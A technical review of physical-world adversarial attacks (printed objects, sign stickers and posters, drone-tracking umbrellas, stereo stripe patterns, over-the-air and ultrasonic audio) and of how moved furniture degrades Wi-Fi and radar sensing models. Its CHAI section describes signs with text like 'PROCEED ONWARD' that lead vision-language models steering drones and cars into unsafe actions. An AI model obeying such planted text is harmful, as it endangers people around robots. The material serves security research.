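They tested the method on a classifier whose parameters they knew. In simulation, they altered 1,000 flat images and put each through 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, the transformations were views of the coloured surface from random positions, with simulated lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photos and the baseball "espresso" in 59. It labelled the turtle correctly in two photos and the baseball in ten. In simulation, the colour change per pixel was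 about 100 times as large for solid objects as for flat images.

### From stop-sign stickers to production cars

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop signs with stickers, using a method called RP2 that still works on ordinary research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four standard image models classified photographs taken from four distances and were right in only 6 of the 16 cases. The longest distance was less than five metres, though, and a moving car that close would have almost passed the sign.

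The results on production cars are much weaker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published sticker attacks, including RP2, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The team couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public object detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

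This gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The team tested each one three times at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The reported rates also predicted poorly which attacks would succeed. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

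Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that one major reason may be the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the result until it passes the sign's position.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker defeats each one with a probability of 90%. The car misses the sign only 35% of the time, because the sticker has to work all ten times. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs only one success, so even a 10% probability per chance gives a 65% success rate. Consecutive camera frames look alike, so the chances are not really independent and the gap between the two attacks is smaller than this example suggests. Still, when Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results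 to allow for the car's memory of signs, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the model.

Memory explains the results of their own road tests less well, because the one car without memory resisted all six combinations tried on it, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. Poor transfer of the attacks from the public detectors to the cars' software is probably a more important cause of the failures.

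### Posters that register as signs

False signs have worked much better on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a system that uses an image generator to design posters that detectors mistake for traffic signs but people see as logos or street art. DiffSign adjusts the generated picture until a known detector reports the chosen sign. It also penalizes pictures that keep obvious features of the real sign, such as the word "STOP".

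The researchers drove two production cars past 60-centimetre posters, ten times for each arrangement, and watched each car's display. Between runs, they drove away to clear the car's memory. One car showed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning for children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of all runs.

With a camera set up like one in a self-driving system, they also measured how often a detector reported the false sign in individual video frames:

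| Poster | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster fooled an older detector, YOLO v4, in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, reported the false sign in every frame at all distances. On a car with memory, the attack has to succeed only briefly, so a low success rate at long range does little to protect the driver.

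The only limit on these posters is what passers-by would notice, because they are not small perturbations of a clean photograph. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the DiffSign images contained a real sign. Only 41% thought that such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would find the poster odd.

### Tracking drones and number-plate cameras

A drone that follows a person often estimates distance from the size of the box that its tracking model draws around them. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, because a smaller box normally means that the person has moved away. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploit this in *FlyTrap* with a printed umbrella that makes the model draw too small a box. The drone's view of the umbrella changes as it approaches, so they optimized the pattern to keep working at ever shorter distances.

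The researchers tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew, and the umbrella always pulled the drone close enough to capture, crash or attack through its sensors. They also captured or crashed three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without access to the drones' software.

The evidence for a patterned car wrap is weaker. At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a wrapped Toyota Yaris past a Flock number-plate camera. The camera recorded the vehicle but didn't classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026). In a follow-up that Carscoops (2026) reported in September, the camera still detected the car when only the body was wrapped, and the pattern sometimes seemed to have no effect. Detection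 failed only after the team also covered the windows. Carscoops mentions no comparison with plain vinyl over the same windows, so the pattern may have contributed little beyond hiding the glass.

### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Many robots and vehicles measure distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways, a quantity called disparity. The distance is

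Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

The calculation depends on matching the right points. Suppose the surface carries identical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. A stripe in the left picture then matches the correct stripe in the right picture and its neighbours equally well. Shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels all fit, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. Only the edges of the pattern, or other objects in the scene, can show which shift is correct.

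*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) described an attack based on this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and a different pattern can make an obstacle seem farther away. The team found the weakness in every kind of system they tested, including conventional matching algorithms and AI models. The article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack works at different distances or in daylight, when a projected pattern is faint.

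Conventional algorithms have the same weakness, so fragile patterns learned in training can't be the whole cause. Better training could teach a model to use more of the surrounding scene, but the stripes alone don't determine the distance. Rampazzi also stresses that a striped fence can produce the same error without any attacker.

*DepthVanish* (2025) found that textures repeated without gaps can mislead stereo systems when software inserts them into images, but perform poorly as printed patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures, which creates a striped pattern, made the patches much more effective. These patches also misled Intel RealSense depth cameras in real scenes.

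*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a computed texture that stays consistent across both views of a stereo camera. In a system-level test on the self-driving platform Baidu Apollo, the car behind kept its speed and lane and hit the textured vehicle. Limiting the texture to printable colours weakened the attack only slightly.

### CHAI: text that a robot follows

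Some newer robots send camera images to a vision-language model, which can describe a scene, read any text in it and recommend an action. This allows attacks that don't depend on small perturbations. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put up signs with large, readable words such as "PROCEED ONWARD". The model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats text from a stranger as an instruction or as reliable information.

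Finding the right sign still takes a search. A language model first proposes short phrases, and the attack software pastes each one into a set of images, submits them to the target model and reports back which phrases worked. Burbano and colleagues limited the resulting list to ten phrases. A second search then chooses the phrase and the colours together, to maximize

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ* ]

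Here Iᵢ is one of the images, g adds a sign with wording and colours π, p is the robot's standard text prompt, and f is the target model. Each term is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. As in expectation over transformation, the search is for one design that works across many views. It tries a batch of signs, keeps the best and generates more like them, so it needs no gradients. The attacker can't see inside the model but knows the robot's prompt and can submit as many test images as the search requires.

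The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B gave the attacker's answer without a sign and with one. In the first three rows, software added the signs to images that the search had not used. The last two rows are from tests with printed signs and a small robot car.

| Task | GPT-4o: without / with sign | InternVL: without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Land a drone on the unsafe roof | 0 / 71.4 | 21.9 / 52.2 |
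| Follow the wrong car | 0 / 91.0 | 15.0 / 66.5 |
| Choose the wrong driving action | 2.1 / 81.9 | 33.1 / 51.3 |
| Drive into an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 / 87.8 | 17.4 / 54.3 |
| Drive into an obstacle, sign beside it | 4.3 / 92.5 | 17.4 / 42.1 |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to manipulate with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. In one response, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign indicated that this was safe.

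Wording matters more than appearance, but both contribute. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words and optimized colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, those with well-chosen words and plain colours 25.5%, and those with well-chosen words and optimized colours 72.8%. Burbano and colleagues also show examples of signs that worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a sign can work even if people nearby can't read it.

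Some CHAI signs are false labels rather than commands. The attack put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car to divert a drone that was looking for a Santa Cruz police car. A person might believe that label too. Making a robot ignore all text would stop such attacks, but the robot would also miss a road worker's sign, and reading unexpected signs is one reason to use these models.

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for the models now available to robot makers. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a newer attack, TRAP, from 2026, which uses a printed patch instead of readable words to take over a robot model's step-by-step reasoning.

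### What a room does to a played sound

A sound played through a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture, much as Wi-Fi signals do. If s is the played sound, the microphone records

y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · s[n − k] + v[n]

where n counts samples in time, v is background noise, and h is the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record after a single sharp click. The sum, called a convolution, adds up delayed copies of the sound, each with its own strength.

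If a room had just one echo, half as strong as the direct sound, and the echo travelled about 1.7 metres farther, it would arrive 5 milliseconds late. A 100 Hz tone repeats every 10 milliseconds, so its echo would arrive half a cycle late and reduce the tone to half its strength. A 200 Hz tone repeats every 5 milliseconds, so its echo would arrive in step and raise the tone to one and a half times its strength. The room would therefore change the balance between the two tones by a factor of three, and moving the microphone would change it again. Such changes easily defeat a weak perturbation that depends on an exact balance between frequencies, and *ClearMask* (2025) notes that these attacks often fail in the physical world for this reason.

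Attackers respond with expectation over transformation, using rooms as the transformations. An earlier attack, Imperio, estimated the impulse response of the room and adjusted the sound to it. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers from unwanted transcription, instead averages over 615 impulse responses recorded in real places:

minimize E[ L(f((x + δ + p) ⊗ r), t) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ τ

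Here x is the speech, δ is the perturbation, p is random noise, r is a randomly chosen impulse response and ⊗ is convolution. The loss L is low when the recognizer f outputs the text t the attacker wants. The full formula also processes the sound before the convolution and adds a term for similarity to the target. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides its perturbation in music and mixes in recorded speech during the search, because people may be talking while the music plays. For attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) replaces these formulas with a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after playback.

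### A test with a speaker and a laptop

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, measured how much each part of the simulation matters. He generated more than 700 virtual rooms, each with a box representing a sofa and one cloth-covered wall representing a curtain, and varied the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. He then searched for one sound that Wav2Vec2, an open speech recognizer, would transcribe as the chosen text in every room. He also simulated the limited frequency range of cheap audio equipment and shifted the sound randomly in time, because the recognizer divides speech into short windows and the attacker can't control where they begin.

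Protopopov played each finished sound ten times through a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop. He counted an attempt as successful only if the transcription matched the chosen text exactly.

| Simulation during the search | Perfect transcriptions | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 40% | 9% |
| No equipment simulation | 20% | 20% |
| No time shifts | 10% | 24% |
| No room simulation | 0% | 87% |

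Without simulated rooms, the attack failed almost completely. With everything included, it succeeded 40% of the time, or in four plays out of ten, with one sound on one set of equipment. But counting only perfect matches as successes understates the danger, because a voice assistant might still act on a command with one wrong word.

All four searches in the table also penalized sound that a listener could notice, using the fact that a loud tone hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Without this penalty, the full version produced no perfect transcriptions and got 44% of the words wrong, although Protopopov had expected the penalty to weaken the attack. The penalized version may have done better because it searched for 11.5 hours, compared with one hour without the penalty. Its search took longer because the program increased the penalty only after the attack had worked in every virtual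 room. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise. A stricter penalty increased the search time so quickly that Protopopov stopped before reaching a sound that people would not notice.

### Inaudible signals exploit the microphone instead

An attacker can also send a voice command as ultrasound, which people can't hear. This attack relies on a flaw in the microphone. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound pressure, but a real one adds a small term proportional to its square. Let the attacker transmit a tone at, say, 30 kHz, with a strength of 1 + m(t), where m(t) is the waveform of a spoken command. Squaring this signal gives

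(1 + m)² · cos²(2πft) = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The first part contains m(t) itself, and the second is ultrasound at twice the frequency, which the device filters out. The device therefore records a command in the audible range that nobody in the room heard.

The speech recognizer then transcribes the command correctly, so adversarial training can't help, just as it can't against the metasurface replays. A microphone that responds less to ultrasound would weaken this attack, but it would do nothing against Protopopov's, whose perturbation lies within the frequency range of ordinary speech.

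## How furniture and walls degrade Wi-Fi and radar models

In tests of *Anti-Fall* (2015), a Wi-Fi fall detector, moving an office sofa from the window side to the door side reduced the share of falls detected from 83% to 76% and raised the false alarm rate from 9% to 34%. Opening a door or window, or switching a light on or off, made little difference. After the sofa was moved, the system missed more falls, as in the example of the elderly man's living room, but the larger effect was that it misclassified more ordinary movements as falls.

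### How direct and reflected waves add

Suppose a 5 GHz wave reaches the receiver directly with a strength of 1 and by way of a cabinet with a strength of 0.3. The combined amplitude is

A = √(1 + 0.3² + 2 · 0.3 · cos φ)

where φ is the phase difference between the two waves. If their crests arrive together, A is 1.3. If the crests of one arrive with the troughs of the other, A is 0.7. All other phase differences give something in between. A 3-centimetre change in the length of the reflected route is half of the 6-centimetre wavelength, so it takes the amplitude from one extreme to the other. If the cabinet reflects the wave almost straight back, moving it 1.5 centimetres is enough, because the wave covers the extra distance twice.

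Radar sorts echoes by distance and direction, so it separates many waves that a Wi-Fi receiver adds together. Echoes in the same cell of the radar's map still add together. At 24 GHz, where a wave is 1.2 centimetres long, moving an object by about 3 millimetres can switch two such echoes from reinforcing to cancelling each other.

The effect of a small movement also depends on the phase difference, φ, at which it starts. According to *FarSense* (2019), a person's chest moves 5 to 12 millimetres with each breath. If the reflection with a strength of 0.3 comes from a chest that moves 5 millimetres, its route changes by up to 1 centimetre and φ by up to 60 degrees. If φ goes from 60 to 120 degrees, the amplitude falls from 1.18 to 0.89. This change is about nine times as large as when φ goes from −30 to 30 degrees, where the amplitude stays between 1.27 and 1.30. Engineers call positions where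 breathing produces such small changes blind spots, and *SA-WiSense* (2025) is one of several systems designed to eliminate them.

### Fresnel zones

Fresnel zones show where in a room a reflector strengthens or weakens the direct signal. The boundary of the nth zone consists of all points Q for which

|TQ| + |QR| − |TR| = n · λ/2

Here T is the transmitter, R is the receiver and λ is the wavelength. The left side is the extra distance a wave travels by going through Q. Each boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the line between the two devices.

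On a 2-metre link, a signal travelling via a point r metres to the side of the midpoint takes a detour of 2√(1 + r²) − 2 metres. The detour reaches 3 centimetres when r is 0.174 metres, so the first Fresnel zone has a radius of about 17 centimetres midway along the link. The next two boundaries lie at about 25 and 30 centimetres. The zones get thinner farther from the line, and a metre away they are only about 2 centimetres thick, so shifting a sofa there by a hand's width can move it across several zones.

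*EmoSense* (2019) explains that reflection itself turns a crest into a trough, so a reflector on the first boundary strengthens the signal and one on the second weakens it. A person walking across the boundaries therefore makes the amplitude rise and fall like a sine wave. *Wital* (2023) points out that walking along a boundary does not change the length of the reflected route, so this route carries hardly any sign of the movement. Inside the first zone, a body or a piece of furniture can also block part of the direct signal.

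### Why software cannot simply subtract the sofa

Subtracting each frequency's average fails to remove the effect of a stationary sofa for three reasons, even though the sofa's reflections are steady.

The sofa changes how the person's reflection combines with the other waves. Suppose the direct wave has a strength of 1, and the sofa's reflection has a strength of 0.3 and arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Together they form a steady wave that lags 17 degrees behind the direct one. Moving the sofa so that its reflection arrives a quarter of a cycle early makes the steady wave lead by 17 degrees. The person's reflection is unchanged, but its phase relative to the steady wave has shifted by 33 degrees. That can turn a position where breathing shows at about half its maximum strength into a blind spot. A walking person crosses many strong and weak zones, so the shift mostly changes when the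 peaks occur.

Waves that bounce off a person can also bounce off a sofa or wall before reaching the receiver. These reflections change when the person moves, so subtracting the average signal doesn't remove them. *Wall-Proximity Matters* (2024) models these paths, which matter in practice because people usually put routers near walls.

Finally, the sofa can stand in the way. Subtraction cannot restore a reflection that never reached the receiver.

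A model trained before the move has not learned to interpret these altered signals. *Validation of Practicality for CSI Sensing Utilizing Machine Learning* (2024) tested models that use Wi-Fi signals to distinguish sitting, standing and sleeping. In another environment, every model's accuracy fell to about 30%, no better than guessing among the three. Because a new environment changes many things at once, this test can't show how much of the loss comes from the furniture.

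### Counting people after the furniture moves

Tanaka, Ikeda and Yonemoto (2025), in *Comprehensive Deployment-Oriented Assessment for Cross-Environment Generalization in Deep Learning-Based mmWave Radar Sensing*, came closer to isolating the effect of furniture. They trained a neural network to count up to three people with a 24 GHz radar. Each recording lasted about seven seconds and contained 60 maps of reflection strength, each with 12 steps of distance and 91 of angle. Convolutional layers processed each map, and a recurrent network then tracked changes over time.

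The training data came from a 4.9 by 6.9 metre room whose walls absorb radio waves. The room was either empty or contained one to four chairs, two desks, or a whiteboard. The researchers collected 1,600 recordings for each number of people, who stood still, walked about, or did a mixture of both. For the new layout, they put three chairs, two desks and the whiteboard in the same room and left the radar where it was. The training data therefore included every kind of furniture in the new layout, but not this combination.

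On the training layouts, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 people. In the new layout, it was 1.25. This measure squares each error before averaging, so large errors count heavily. For comparison, a program that ignores the radar and always answers 1.5 is wrong by 1.5 when the room holds nobody or three people, and by 0.5 otherwise. All four cases were equally common in the test, so its error is

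√((1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) / 4) ≈ 1.12

By this measure, the network did worse than a program with no sensor that always gives the same answer. Its mean absolute error, which doesn't give large errors extra weight, was 0.87 people, compared with 1.00 for the constant answer. The network therefore got some information from the radar but made some large errors. A counter that was exactly right about half the time and off by 1.8 people otherwise would have nearly the same two scores.

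The furniture may not be the only cause of the increase from 0.08 to 1.25. The test recordings for the training layouts were collected together with the training recordings, while those for the new layout were collected separately, so clothing, walking routes or the radar's temperature could also have differed. Tanaka and colleagues do not report recording an old layout again on a later day, which would have separated the effect of the furniture from these other differences.

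### Remedies that need no data from the new layout

Tanaka and colleagues tested several ways to make the network less dependent on the layout. The table gives the error for each, measured in number of people. For comparison, the last row gives the error from always answering with the same number.

| Method | Root-mean-square error, training layouts | Root-mean-square error, new layout | Mean absolute error, new layout |
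|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| Weighting by variation over time | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Setting steady cells to zero | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Subtracting a learned background (autoencoder) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Band-pass filter | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage high-pass filter | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Training on flipped maps | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Training on randomly scaled maps | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
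| Training with dropped frames | 0.06 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Always answering 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The most successful method uses the fact that people breathe and sway while furniture stays still. For each cell of the map, the software calculates σ, the standard deviation of the reflection strength over the 60 frames, and multiplies the cell's values by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σ − 0.02) / 0.01))

In an empty room, the median σ was 0.013, which gives a weight of 0.33. With people present, the median was at least 0.046, which gives a weight of at least 0.93. A perfectly steady cell still keeps 12% of its strength, so a large metal cabinet doesn't disappear completely. The simpler method sets every cell with a σ of 0.02 or less to zero. It removes more clutter, but it also removes the weak signals of people who barely move, which may be why it did slightly worse.

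The autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. Tanaka and colleagues trained it on 2,200 recordings of the room without people, so that it would reproduce the background, and then subtracted its output from each new recording. The training data did not include the new arrangement of furniture, and they suspect that the autoencoder had fitted the training layouts too closely.

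The filters failed differently. They were meant to keep the frequencies of breathing and swaying, but the networks apparently learned nothing from the filtered data. Even in the training layouts, their errors match those of the constant answer. Tanaka and colleagues blame irregular timing in the recordings and the spread of human reflections over many frequencies. The short recordings may also have contributed. One filter was supposed to remove changes slower than 0.05 Hz, but one cycle at that frequency takes 20 seconds, almost three times as long as a recording. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a well-designed filter could cope with moved furniture.

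The last three methods are forms of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training data. With each of them, the root-mean-square error was still higher than that of the constant answer. Flipping a map or changing its brightness by up to 5% doesn't produce the echoes of a desk next to a whiteboard, so the added copies didn't include new layouts.

### Adapting to a new room with local examples

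The researchers also took the network with weighted inputs to an ordinary meeting room with plasterboard walls and at least ten pieces of furniture. Without further training, its root-mean-square error was 0.70 people. They then continued training on labelled recordings from that room and tested on 400 others:

| Local recordings used for training | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
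| 0 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 540 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Recording 540 samples of seven seconds each takes about an hour, and somebody has to note how many people are in the room during that time. An installer might do this in an office, but it is a lot to ask of every household.

Tanaka and colleagues conclude that weighting suits moderate changes, such as moved furniture, and that retraining is necessary for a very different room. However, with weighting alone, the error was only slightly higher in the very different room, a meeting room, than in the rearranged training room (0.70 against 0.62). They didn't try retraining in the rearranged room, where it might have helped just as much.

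The researchers collected the training and test recordings in the same meeting room, with its layout unchanged. The low error therefore shows that the network can learn a new room, but not that it will still work after someone moves the tables. The study also involved only three men in their thirties and forties, so it can't show how well the method works for children, frail people or anyone else the network wasn't trained on.

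Other systems retrain only a small part of the model. In *WiFi Sensing via Reservoir Computing*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) keep fixed the part that processes a gesture over time and adjust only the part that uses its output to identify the gesture. The F1 score was 89.2% under familiar conditions and averaged 82.0% when they changed the room, the person, the receiver's position, or the person's position or orientation. A few labelled examples of each gesture raised it to 88.5%. In *FuseFi* (2025), accuracy fell from 96.9% to 41.6% for people who were not in the model's training data, then rose to 91.3% with about two minutes of labelled data from each new person.

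Large training sets reduce the need for local data but may not remove it. In an example from the survey by Wang and colleagues, training on about 30,000 samples from the XRF55 dataset made a model insensitive to a person's position and direction, but the model still relied on a few local examples for new environments.

### Do simple rules cope better?

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rule-Based, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning in Human Estimation*, Tanaka, Ikeda and Yonemoto (2025) compared the neural network with four other ways of counting people in the same absorbing room. One, a rule-based method, marks the cells where the reflection varies over time, removes isolated cells and counts the remaining connected patches of a plausible size and shape. The other three are older learning methods that work from 18 summary statistics. All five methods used inputs weighted by variation.

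The table gives percentages. The last column is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers in the paper.

| Method | Right number, training layouts | Right number, new layout | Right about whether anyone is there, new layout | Single person missed, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 48.9 | 49.2 | 95.6 | 10.5 |
| Random forest | 82.6 | 62.9 | 98.7 | 5.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9 | 63.1 | 98.9 | 4.5 |
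| Support vector machine | 77.7 | 64.7 | 98.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | 98.3 | 62.0 | 98.5 | 6.0 |

In the new layout, the neural network's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points while the rules' accuracy held steady, but the network was still right more often. Tanaka and colleagues see an essentially inevitable trade-off between accuracy in a familiar layout and robustness in a new one. However, the rules were stable partly because they rarely distinguished between group sizes. In the new layout, they classified most recordings of two or three people as one person, and recognized only 12% of the groups of three.

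Detecting whether anyone was in the room was much easier than counting people, and no method scored below 95%. But in the new layout, the neural network mistook a single person for an empty room in 24 of 400 recordings, an error it never made in the training layouts. This error matters to someone who lives alone, but it is less visible in the overall score, which is raised by recordings with two or three people that the network never mistook for an empty room.

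### BeamLens: subtracting a recording of the empty room

*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss in new rooms. Its system, BeamLens, uses beamforming feedback, a compressed summary of the channel that Wi-Fi devices send to a router so that it can aim its signal. Two routers with their antennas arranged horizontally and vertically provide two views of a person. For each view, the software estimates the direction in which each wave left the router and how much later than the direct wave it arrived. It then produces a heatmap in which walls, furniture and people appear as bright areas.

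Before each session, BeamLens records the empty room for several seconds and averages the heatmaps into a background B. It then replaces each new heatmap S with

max(Norm(S) − Norm(B), 0)

Norm rescales a heatmap to values from 0 to 1, and the maximum sets negative differences to zero. A neural network then processes the result.

Eight people performed 12 activities in two laboratories and a corridor. The researchers first trained on all three places and then, for each place in turn, trained only on the other two:

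| Test room | Accuracy with this room in the training data | Accuracy with this room held out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory 2 | 89.5% | 87.3% |
| Corridor | 89.7% | 86.6% |

BeamLens also stayed fairly accurate when a wooden board blocked the direct path between the devices in each link. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.8%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small loss in new rooms to background subtraction and to pretraining on unlabelled data. They tested the system without several of its other parts, but never without background subtraction, so its contribution is unknown. The rooms were also similar. The laboratories were almost the same size, and in all three places the devices stood the same distances apart, with the person 1.5 metres from the line between the routers. In a home, the placement of the devices would depend on where the sockets and shelves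 are.

The system's other outputs also lost little accuracy in new rooms. For a person's silhouette, the overlap with the correct shape was 70.6%, and it fell by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points in a new room. But a program that always draws the average silhouette gets 65.6% without any sensor, so the Wi-Fi signal added only 5 points, and the drop is up to a quarter of that.

### Still people and moved objects

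BeamLens compares the room with an earlier recording, while the weighting in the people-counting study keeps whatever varies during the current one. This gives them nearly opposite weaknesses:

| Event | Subtracting a recording of the empty room | Keeping what varies over time |
|---|---|---|
| A person keeps still | The person remains visible | The person fades, apart from breathing and swaying |
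| Someone moves a chair and leaves | The chair appears as a new object until the next empty-room recording | The chair fades once it stands still |
| A fan or another person moves in the background | The movement remains visible | The movement remains visible |

BeamLens's main test used only activities that involve movement, such as squatting, kicking and walking. In a separate test, a participant stood at eight known positions, and the system estimated the edges of the body with an average error of 7.8 degrees. This suggests that a person who keeps still remains visible after the subtraction. That would be valuable for a fall detector, because someone who has fallen may lie motionless for a long time.

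The background recording goes out of date when furniture moves. Suppose a chair had a value of 0.5 in the recording, and someone has since moved it. If a person with a value of 0.6 now stands in the chair's old place, subtraction leaves only 0.1. The chair keeps its full value in its new place, so the system may mistake it for a person. A fresh recording would solve this, but everyone has to leave the room first. Software could instead update the background continuously, but a person who lies still for long enough would then become part of it.

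The subtraction can also introduce errors even when nobody has moved the furniture. Suppose the direct wave is the brightest point of the heatmap and a cabinet has a value of 0.3. If a person halves the brightness of the direct wave, rescaling doubles the other values, so the cabinet rises to 0.6 and the subtraction leaves 0.3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling removes absolute differences in energy and that setting negative values to zero discards places where the person weakened an echo. They describe the step as suppressing the background rather than separating it exactly.

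Separating a person's reflection exactly from the signal of the empty room would require reliable phase measurements. In the earlier example, the direct wave of 1 can stand for the empty room and the reflection of 0.3 for the person. Subtracting the empty room's amplitude from the combined amplitude then gives anything from −0.3 to 0.3, depending on the phase difference, and only 0.04 when the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. A receiver that measured phase accurately could subtract the complete wave and would always get a reflection with a strength of 0.3. The result would still depend on the room, because it would include waves that travelled from the person to the furniture and on to the receiver.

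Neither method handles a background that keeps moving. In *Fine-grained Finger Gesture Recognition Using WiFi Signals* (2021), people walking nearby disturbed the measurements more than changed furniture did. A technique for removing environmental noise helped in both cases.

### CREWS: when the devices move

Moving a router or receiver changes the length of every route at once. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CREWS*, studied this with eight Wi-Fi receivers that together recognize six activities. Each receiver has its own small network, which condenses its measurements into a short list of numbers zₖ. A server combines the lists that arrive before a deadline:

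answer = Φ( (1/|S|) · Σ Ψ(zₖ) ), summed over the receivers k in S

S is the set of receivers whose lists arrived in time, |S| is their number, and Ψ and Φ are networks on the server. Because the server takes an average, the order and number of lists can vary. At regular intervals, the system also moves the parameters of each receiver's network partway towards the average across all receivers, which keeps the networks similar.

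In the hardest test, pairs of receivers swapped places between two areas, one with a poorer connection. CREWS's accuracy fell from 98.80% to 91.24%. The accuracy of FewSense, an earlier system, fell to 17.84%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Ten labelled examples of each activity raised FewSense's accuracy only to 27.24%, a much smaller gain than local examples gave in the studies of new rooms and people. Chen and colleagues explain that a fixed set of examples can't represent a system in which the available receivers keep changing.

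The swap is a fairly easy test for CREWS because it changed which network received each location's measurements but kept the same set of locations. If all eight networks had identical parameters, exchanging their measurements would not change the average. The test therefore shows that the networks had become nearly interchangeable, which is useful when someone plugs devices back in at the wrong sockets. It does not cover a receiver in a new location or a sofa placed in front of one, either of which would produce measurements that no network had learned from.

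### Why randomly split test data hide the failure

Researchers commonly pool all their recordings, randomly select some for testing, and train on the rest. If the recordings come from three rooms, all three appear in both the training and test sets. A model that has learned each room's multipath can also use it during testing, and the score doesn't measure how much the model depends on it.

Overlapping windows make the problem worse. Suppose software cuts a long recording into five-second windows that start half a second apart, then randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. Each test window shares 90% of its data with each neighboring window, and the chance that at least one of its two neighbors is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The test then mostly measures whether the model recognizes data nearly identical to its training data.

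Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much a random split overstates the performance of a model that locates smartphones in a mine from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split gave a score 0.14 higher than a test on a new phone and 0.41 higher than a test on a new person. The size of the effect may differ for Wi-Fi and radar, but randomly splitting overlapping windows leaks test data into the training set for any sensor.

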